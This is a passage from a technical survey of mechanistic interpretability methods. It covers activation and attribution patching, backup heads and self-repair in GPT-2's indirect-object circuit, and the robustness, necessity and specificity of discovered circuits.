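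The same calculation provides a warning ratio, the size of the omitted second term divided by the size of the estimate. For head 4.11 this ratio was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M that threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. A researcher still has to check each new model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied both kinds of patching to two robot-control models and found that attribution patching closely tracked activation patching in only one.

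### Replacement, metric and corrupted prompt

Activation patching has no approximation error, but its results depend on how the researcher sets it up. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small. They restored one head's clean output at a time in a corrupted run and averaged the effect over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean for all heads. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to other names, almost every variant of the method detected all three name movers. The first corruption changes which name is repeated, and the second changes the names themselves,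 so patching traces different information through the model in each case.

The kind of corruption also affects the score. Some studies add strong random noise to a word's token vector instead of swapping the word. Under noise, head 0.10 seemed to harm the model's performance, although it helps on ordinary prompts. The name movers put 58% of their attention on "Mary" on clean prompts, but with noise they put 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only about half of the logit difference under noise, but all of it when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, and recommend swapping words where possible.

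Their results on metrics show that measuring probability can miss a head's effect because probability cannot fall below zero. Head 11.10 lowers the probability of the right name. In the corrupted run that probability was already 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it detected the head.

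Later studies suggest that the problem extends from single heads to whole circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate nodes or edges. Each of the earlier studies it compares made a different combination of choices. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) kept the data fixed and varied how EAP-IG combined its scores and which replacement it used. They tested a Llama model with one billion parameters on the task of giving a later year than the one in the prompt. One combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so faithfulness gives no reason to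 prefer either.

Their IOI results look just as unstable but are less informative. Those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Since none of the circuits reproduces the behaviour, the differences between them are weak evidence about the heads that produce it.

### Variation between prompts

Even when every setting is fixed, a score averages effects that can vary widely from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small for each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to the existing variation.

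This variation matters less for the strongest components. With a standard deviation of half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is small enough to separate a strong edge from a weak one. But a circuit also depends on the edges near the cut-off, where many scores lie so close together that small errors can change which edges are included.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling prompts with replacement, and reran the whole search on each. They compared circuits by dividing the number of edges found in both by the number found in at least one. The average over three tasks and three models was 0.561, equivalent to two circuits of 100 edges each sharing about 72. Results varied more in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small. They propose 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, or about 89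 shared edges out of 100.

The other comparisons were more favourable, at 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The difference between the resampling and new-dataset results is hard to interpret, because both methods should produce about the same variation when the datasets are the same size. The paraphrasing figure also omits one of the three tasks, so the averages are not strictly comparable. All of these figures count weak and strong edges equally. As Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, a stable core might remain while the weaker edges vary.

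### Normalisation and ceilings

Direct logit attribution holds the scale factor s fixed, but removing a head changes it, and the resulting error can be large. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the method's scores with the true direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of general text. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the effects, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned a version of the model that replaces each varying scale factor with a constant, and in that version the gap was zero. Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, which fits Zhang and Wang's finding that its main errors have other sources.

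The 49% figure probably overstates the problem for a task like IOI, because Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of the correct next token alone rather than a logit difference. A change in s rescales all the logits by the same factor, so it shifts a single logit of 15 five times as much as a logit difference of 3. The problem also looked smaller in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which compared scores of this kind with path patching for MLP neurons on the narrow year task and found that the results differed only in magnitude.

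The error can be much larger in models that normalise in a different place. In GPT-2 and Llama, a layer's heads and MLP block read a rescaled copy of the stream and add their raw output to the stream itself. The OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models rescale the output before adding it. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added up the contributions of all the heads, MLP blocks and token vectors in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to a direction associated with refusing requests. The sum should have equalled the stream's value along that direction, but it was 3.05 times as large because the calculation used the raw outputs instead of the rescaled ones.

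The original check required the sum to be at least 90% of the true value, so a sum that was too large still passed. The revised check also rejects sums above 110%. Multiplying each raw output by the model's scale factor brought the ratio of the sum to the true value to 0.9999. This correction raised the MLP blocks' share from 0.23 to 0.38, so the mistake had distorted comparisons between components as well as the total.

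Reblitz-Richardson also describes a ceiling effect that made patching appear not to work. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping content between paired requests changed a measure of refusal erratically, with a standard deviation of 0.31 around a median of 0.029. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, which left the measure little room to move. The same patch consistently shifted a measure of the model's moral judgement, so the patch was working. This suggests choosing prompts on which the outcome can move in either direction and testing a second outcome that the patch ought to affect. The evidence comes from a single research programme, which showed each of these errors in only one or two models.

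### Attention weights

A head's effect depends on what information it carries over as well as where it attends, so strong attention to "Mary" can make a head look more important than it is. If later components ignore the head's output, an attention weight of 0.9 has no effect on the answer, and a head with a weight of 0.2 can matter more. Heads with similar attention patterns can also have opposite effects. According to Wang and colleagues, the negative heads of the IOI circuit attend to names much as the name movers do, but make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to.

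An attention pattern can suggest what a head does, but only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on that head. Researchers argued over this before circuit studies became common. According to the review by Kadem and Zheng, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. That same year, Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important when removed, and Voita and colleagues trained masks that could switch off most heads without a catastrophic loss of performance.

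### Directions inside a component

Researchers who want to know what information a component carries often patch a single direction in its activity and leave the rest alone. If v is a vector of length one, and p and p′ are the projections of the activity onto v on the original prompt and on the other one, the patched activity is

a + (p′ − p) · v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer in the expected way without using the model's normal pathway. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units, with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the third carries the signal.

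Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the difference in the first unit, which normally has no effect, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along this direction.

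Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and earlier work had found no significant role for it in IOI. Patching the whole block increased the preference for the right name by 8%. But patching a single direction that they had trained inside the block removed 46.7% of the preference. Much of that direction lay in dimensions that the block's output matrix discards, and patching only the part that the matrix keeps reduced the effect to 13.5%. In the corresponding check on a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

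Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can also reject a good direction. They apply it to the third unit of the three-unit network, which does carry the signal. Patching from input 5 into a run on input 1, along only the part of that direction that affects the output, gives 1.8 instead of 5. But if that part is rescaled to length one, as the formula above requires, the patch gives 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output, so this network can't show whether the check works.

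Wu and colleagues' second objection is to the size of the effect in GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a 50% fall in the logit difference can be trivial, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. They are right that percentages can mislead, but the average logit difference here was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6. A low rate of flipped answers also doesn't show that relevant structure is absent. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer-8 head separately, the rate was 0% for every head, even 8.6 and 8.10, which they identified in further tests as the most important heads in that layer.

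The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the effect. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common, but regard them as facts about how networks represent information and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' distinction still matters for claims about what GPT-2 does on ordinary prompts, because a pathway active only under patching does not explain the model's normal answer. Scores for whole heads are less prone to this problem, since patching a whole head inserts an output that the head produced on another prompt. Single directions inside a head are also safer to patch than those inside an MLP block. In GPT-2 small, the MLP output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it must discard at least 2,304 dimensions. A head maps 64 numbers to 768 and need not discard any, although later components may still leave part of its output unused.

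## Whether the selected heads are necessary and sufficient

The second premise is about the selected heads as a group: the behaviour should disappear when they are removed and remain when only they are kept. Even an exact score for every head would not establish this. One head can compensate for the loss of another, so the effect of removing a group may be very different from the sum of the effects of removing its members.

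### Four criteria

Let M be the set of all model components, C a circuit within it, M \ C the model without the circuit, and ∅ the empty set. F(X) is the average logit difference when the components in X run normally and all others are ablated. Wang and colleagues define sufficiency (which they call faithfulness), completeness and minimality in these terms, and the same notation can express necessity.

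- Sufficiency: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Necessity: F(M \ C) is close to F(∅), so the model without the circuit does no better than with everything ablated.
- Completeness: F(C \ K) is close to F(M \ K) for every subset K of the circuit. The circuit has to keep matching the model when the same heads are missing from both.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads in C such that removing v from C \ K changes F substantially. Every head has to matter, if only once certain others are gone.

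Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry the verdict of a film review to the last position, and later layers need it from only one of them. The logit difference is 3.0 with either or both heads and 0 with neither, so the circuit {A} is sufficient but not necessary. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so a ranking by ablation score puts both at the bottom, next to heads that don't affect the task, even though ablating both destroys the behaviour. Denoising would find both heads but wouldn't show that they are redundant.

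If the model also has a head P, which directs A and B to the adjective, and a head D, which does nothing, then it needs P and at least one of A and B.

| Circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | no | yes | no | no |
| P, A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| P, A, B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P, A, B, D | yes | yes | yes | no |

The circuit {P, A} passes both tests in the second premise even though it omits B. The necessity test removes the whole circuit, including P, and B can't work without P, so the test can't show that B can replace A. Removing only A reveals the omission, because the circuit drops to 0 while the model stays at 3.0.

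Completeness is the most demanding of the four criteria. It implies sufficiency (take K to be empty) and necessity (take K to be all of C), but a circuit can be both sufficient and necessary without being complete. These are the only implications between single criteria. Minimality, for instance, guarantees neither sufficiency nor necessity. If three heads each add 1.0 to the answer, any one of them is a minimal circuit but is neither sufficient nor necessary. Completeness is also the hardest criterion to test, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

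### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy when they removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once. These heads have the largest direct effects in favour of the right name, yet the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching in the model without those heads to identify the eight backup heads. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

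Judged on sufficiency alone, the circuit would have looked better without its backup and negative heads. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit of 13 heads without them, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But when they removed whole groups of heads from both the model and the smaller circuit, the model did much better than the circuit because it still had its backup heads.

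The 26-head circuit passed the tests with those group removals and with random removals. It failed a harder test, in which a search built up K one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. The sets that the search found mixed heads from several groups and mostly had no obvious interpretation. This result shows that the 26 heads are not a complete account of how the model can do IOI. The size of the gap doesn't measure how much the explanation omits on ordinary prompts, because a search for the worst case may drive the model into states that no prompt would produce. The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a K for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

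### Negative heads and copy suppression

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the correct name, which is odd for part of an IOI mechanism. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this through the behaviour of 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. Such repetitions are often wrong, so the head improves the model's predictions overall, but in IOI the correct answer is a name that has already appeared.

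The evidence for this account is unusually broad. The head's weights imply that, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues ablated everything in the head's output except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across web text. They don't claim to explain when the suppression occurs or how strong it will be.

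Copy suppression can make a model look as if it has backup heads when it has none. Suppose the name movers raise the logit difference by 3.0 and a negative head responds by lowering it by 1.0. Removing the name movers also leaves the negative head with nothing to suppress, so the logit difference falls by only 2.0. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers in IOI, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. The backup heads, by contrast, had not lowered the logit difference before the removal, and began to raise it only afterwards.

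### Self-repair outside IOI

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. They then compared the ablated layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token with the changes in the direct effects of later layers. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

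Later attention layers provided part of the compensation by contributing more after the ablation. The rest came from MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's score but lowered it less after the ablation. By layer 23, the MLP blocks accounted for almost all of the compensation. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused backup heads. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

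Whole layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are still a narrow set. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads on general text, in models from several families. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The analysis focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The model partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted better without the head. The direct effect of head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had no clear relation to the result of removing it.

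Some of this repair involves no other component. Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual stream, and the normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. For a head with nothing after it except the normalisation,

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · (change in direct effect)

where s and s′ are the scale factors before and after the removal. Take a head that contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and suppose that removing it makes s/s′ equal to 1.02. The change is 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

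Rushing and Nanda estimate the share due to normalisation at around 30% and attribute the rest of the self-repair to later heads and MLP blocks. They warn that this figure is rough. It is also ambiguous, because they describe it once as a share of the self-repair and once as a share of the head's direct effect. In the example with 0.3 of self-repair, 30% would be 0.09 on the first reading and 0.15 on the second. As with direct logit attribution, normalisation probably has a smaller effect in IOI studies, because they measure a logit difference instead of a single logit.

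The MLP contribution often comes mainly from a few neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, any given neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on at most 16% of tokens, so a researcher can't complete the circuit by adding one fixed set of backup neurons.

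More recent work suggests that compensation may be partly a by-product of how layers normally interact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had written, and changing the strength of a layer's output changed the next layer's correction. Removing a layer in such a model would also remove the need for that correction, so the net loss would understate what the removed layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain the IOI backups, but the difference is a reason to doubt that ablations in GPT-2 small are a good guide to ablations in newer models.

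Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is usually not a serious problem for finding circuits. A circuit study only has to sort heads into important and unimportant, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so self-repair that hides part of a head's importance seldom changes how the head is classified. This is a good argument when repair is partial, but they accept that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, which most circuit studies use. In IOI, removing three of the most important heads reduced performance by only 5%.

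Rushing and Nanda also suggest that backup heads might exist because several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and then marking it as done. As evidence, the IOI backup heads move names in other text, and they start doing so in IOI when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. "Backup" would then describe what a head does on these prompts rather than a permanent role. The idea doesn't fit every head, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

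### How the ablation changes the faithfulness score

The IOI circuit's score of 87% comes from one particular procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tested the same circuit under several variations:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | much higher |
| Use outputs from single corrupted prompts instead of an average | lower |
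| Ignore the token positions specified in the circuit | lower |
| Average over more corrupted prompts | higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt | much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the test closest to their claim. This test gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Such a score matches the full model no better than one equally far below 100%.

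The last row of the table depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. On real prompts, some percentages reach the tens of thousands. Dividing the averages is more sensible, but it can hide that a circuit overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others. In the IOI data, the percentages for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 points.

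The way an edge is ablated can also change what the circuit is supposed to explain. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. One Tracr model computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". An edge into its attention head carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's content with that from another input therefore changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the model. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position is part of the task. Three automated methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they used the same kind of ablation that was used to define it.

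The same applies to IOI, where mean ablation over three-name prompts keeps the information that some name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which one. Zero ablation removes that information too. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only if the ablation is specified, and scores from different ablations can't be ranked together.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

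Is 87% a good score? The number alone doesn't answer this, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance on a prompt is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance on it.
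- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these to two Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function. Both come from very small transformers. The other two come from GPT-2 small, and one of them, the greater-than circuit, handles the year task.

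| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Neither circuit from GPT-2 small passed any of the tests, but the tests are strict. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores below the model, but not by how much, so a circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the data didn't reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not check how often their tests would miss one.

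The minimality result is also less damaging than it looks. Shi and colleagues remove one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit. In the two-head example, this would make both A and B look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' definition allows other heads to be removed first, which can reveal a backup's contribution. The IOI circuit can therefore pass their version of minimality and fail Shi and colleagues' version. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Some of those IOI edges may belong to backups, which a test of the intact circuit cannot distinguish from heads that contribute nothing.

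All four circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Even random circuits this large are easy to beat, because they fail if they miss any essential edge. If a task needs 20 particular edges, a random 90% of the model's edges includes all 20 only about 12% of the time. The comparison shows that the published circuits contain important edges, but not that they contain exactly the right ones.

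For necessity, the random comparison needs more care, since removing any large set of components damages a model. Li and Subramani ablated each circuit and then a matched random control, a set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks drawn from outside the circuit. They define

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

Across five models with two to four billion parameters, this was clearly positive for IOI, addition and three sets of multiple-choice questions. It was low for Boolean logic, even though largely the same components had scored highly across prompts. A consistently high score therefore does not guarantee that the model depends on a component more than on others of the same kind.

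Shi and colleagues also found that, in IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough on its own to establish the circuit's quality.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if a circuit passed all of these tests, other circuits might pass them too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three units each.

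They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. They found 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They then worked in the other direction, taking two algorithms for XOR and searching for parts of the network that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activity in the network always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

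These explanations mostly contradict one another. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods have different intermediate steps, so claiming that the network uses one implies that it doesn't use the other.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit reading. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

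The counts overstate the number of different mechanisms, because a valid circuit with a harmless extra unit counts as another valid circuit. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so matching its behaviour rules out few circuits. Training on several gates reduced the counts, which suggests that a richer behaviour would rule out more. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that more than one explanation remained even when they selected for simplicity. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

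No one can run the same search on a language model. The closest evidence is that Li and Subramani's EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlap by only 23%. This might mean that a model has several adequate circuits, or merely that one or both methods score heads badly.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If it correctly predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it, it is useful even if a rival would do equally well. Méloux and colleagues treat this position as reasonable and point out that Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds in the dispute over misleading directions. Whether the reply works depends on what the explanation is used for. In the two-head example, the circuit {A} predicts every answer of the intact model, and restoring A repairs a corrupted run. But ablating A has no effect, so {A} is the wrong explanation for someone who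 wants to switch the behaviour off.

The other reply is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing them from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a valid summary of a detailed one. The theory requires the summary to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out. That would rule out {A}, because B has an effect whenever A is missing. It would also make explanations larger and harder to check, and there is no proof that only one would meet the requirements. Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions from different basic quantities. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, prefer to avoid the problem by building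 human-readable concepts into a model during training instead of looking for an explanation afterwards.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the tests stricter by using software that can prove statements about a network for a whole continuous range of values, where ordinary tests check only a sample. The software can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model throughout a region of inputs, or throughout a range of replacement values for the ablated parts. It can also certify several forms of minimality. A guarantee over replacement values would directly address the sensitivity of faithfulness scores to the choice of ablation. The experiments so far are on vision models. Such guarantees would cover less of what matters for IOI, because rewording a sentence changes its tokens in discrete steps, whereas images change continuously.

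*Certified Circuits* (2026) finds circuits that provably stay the same under any edit to the dataset up to a stated size. It repeats the circuit search with examples randomly deleted and abstains on components for which the result isn't clear enough. The certified circuits were also smaller, more sufficient and better on unfamiliar data. The method deals with disagreement between circuits that comes from which prompts a researcher happened to use, but it doesn't rule out a different circuit that is just as stable and sufficient.

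## Whether the heads belong to the task

The third premise, specificity, is that removing a task's components should harm that task more than other tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting the output of head 1.29 to zero lowers the model's accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on general language tests. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found several such heads, which they call universal. A universal head can't explain how the model does one task in particular, because it would appear in the explanations of all the others.

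A circuit should also be consistent, meaning that the same components matter on most individual prompts of a task. Otherwise it describes an average that few prompts resemble. A universal head is consistent but not specific. A component that helps only when the answer is "Mary" might be specific to IOI, but it would matter on very few prompts.

### The same components across prompts and across tasks

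Li and Subramani measured both properties on the same five models and six tasks as their necessity test. For each task, they scored components on 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others. They defined a single-prompt circuit as the 10% of components that scored highest on that prompt, and the task's consensus circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the single-prompt circuits.

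Their measure of consistency is

reuse = average over prompts of (components in both the prompt's circuit and the consensus circuit) / (components in the prompt's circuit)

Median reuse was 88.6% with EAP-IG scores and 78.4% with RelP scores. If the scores were random, each component would appear in about a tenth of the single-prompt circuits, so the consensus circuit would be empty and reuse would be zero. Reuse falls under stricter definitions. Mean reuse with EAP-IG was 38.5% when the consensus circuit kept only components that appeared on every prompt.

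To measure specificity, they ablated each task's consensus circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. Let drop(A, B) be the accuracy that task A loses when task B's circuit is gone. Then

specificity gap of A = drop(A, A) − average of drop(A, B) over the other five tasks

Under zero ablation, the average gap was 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so ablating the addition circuit typically damaged IOI about as much as ablating the IOI circuit did. Mean ablation gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

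| Model | Heads as a share of EAP-IG circuits | Gap, EAP-IG components | Gap, RelP components | Gap, EAP-IG neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0–17% | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0–5% | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51–74% | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 53–70% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63–71% | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 |

The RelP average comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. In the other three models, neither method found component circuits with a gap above 3 points.

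Overlap between the circuits explains much of this. Two tasks' EAP-IG circuits shared on average 56% of the components that appeared in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%, so the choice of scoring method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. This makes it harder to infer a task's mechanism from a list of components.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the components that the circuits did not share were more specific to their tasks. For each pair of tasks, they ablated the shared and exclusive components separately. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive ones mostly harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the clear exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of its accuracy but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

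In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads) appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which is common for heads that have no information to move. Head 15.18 puts 74% on the body of the prompt, much of it on the words that determine the answer (34% on the digits in addition, 47% on the names in IOI). Head 9.21 attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These figures come from 16 prompts per task and describe only where the heads attend. Still, 15.18 seems to perform a specific function that many tasks need, unlike a head that matters only because removing it breaks the model.

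### Neurons and features

The results reversed when Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, of which these models have 229,000 to 350,000. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered the task's score by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit (26.8 with RelP). But median reuse was only 3.9%, so most neurons that mattered on one prompt did not matter on another.

This contrast may come partly from circuit size. In Gemma 2 2B, a consensus circuit of components contains about 10% of all components, whereas one of neurons contains about 1% of all neurons. Removing a large set can ruin every task, which brings the gap close to zero whatever the set contains. Two results give this explanation some support. When Li and Subramani raised the first cut-off from 10% to 30%, which enlarges the circuits, the neuron gap shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points. With a cut-off of 1%,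 the component circuit for addition was specific in most models.

They also tested a third unit in Gemma 2 2B, the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct the model's activity by combining a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one readable concept. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only somewhat more consistent, with a mean reuse of 17.3% compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits. Component circuits in the same model had a reuse of at least 91% on every task.

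Li and Subramani's IOI result suggests why consistency is so low at the feature level. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating the top features of each individual prompt cut the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. One would expect this if some features stand for particular names. The same head can copy "Mary" on one prompt and "Tom" on another, so an explanation like "find the repeated name and suppress it" suits heads better than features. Low reuse of features is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm that works the same way for every name.

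Specificity at this level also varies by task. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating feature groups for facts about countries left accuracy on most other prompts at or near 100%. Ablating feature groups for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on all tasks, to as low as 62–73%.

### Heads without the MLP blocks

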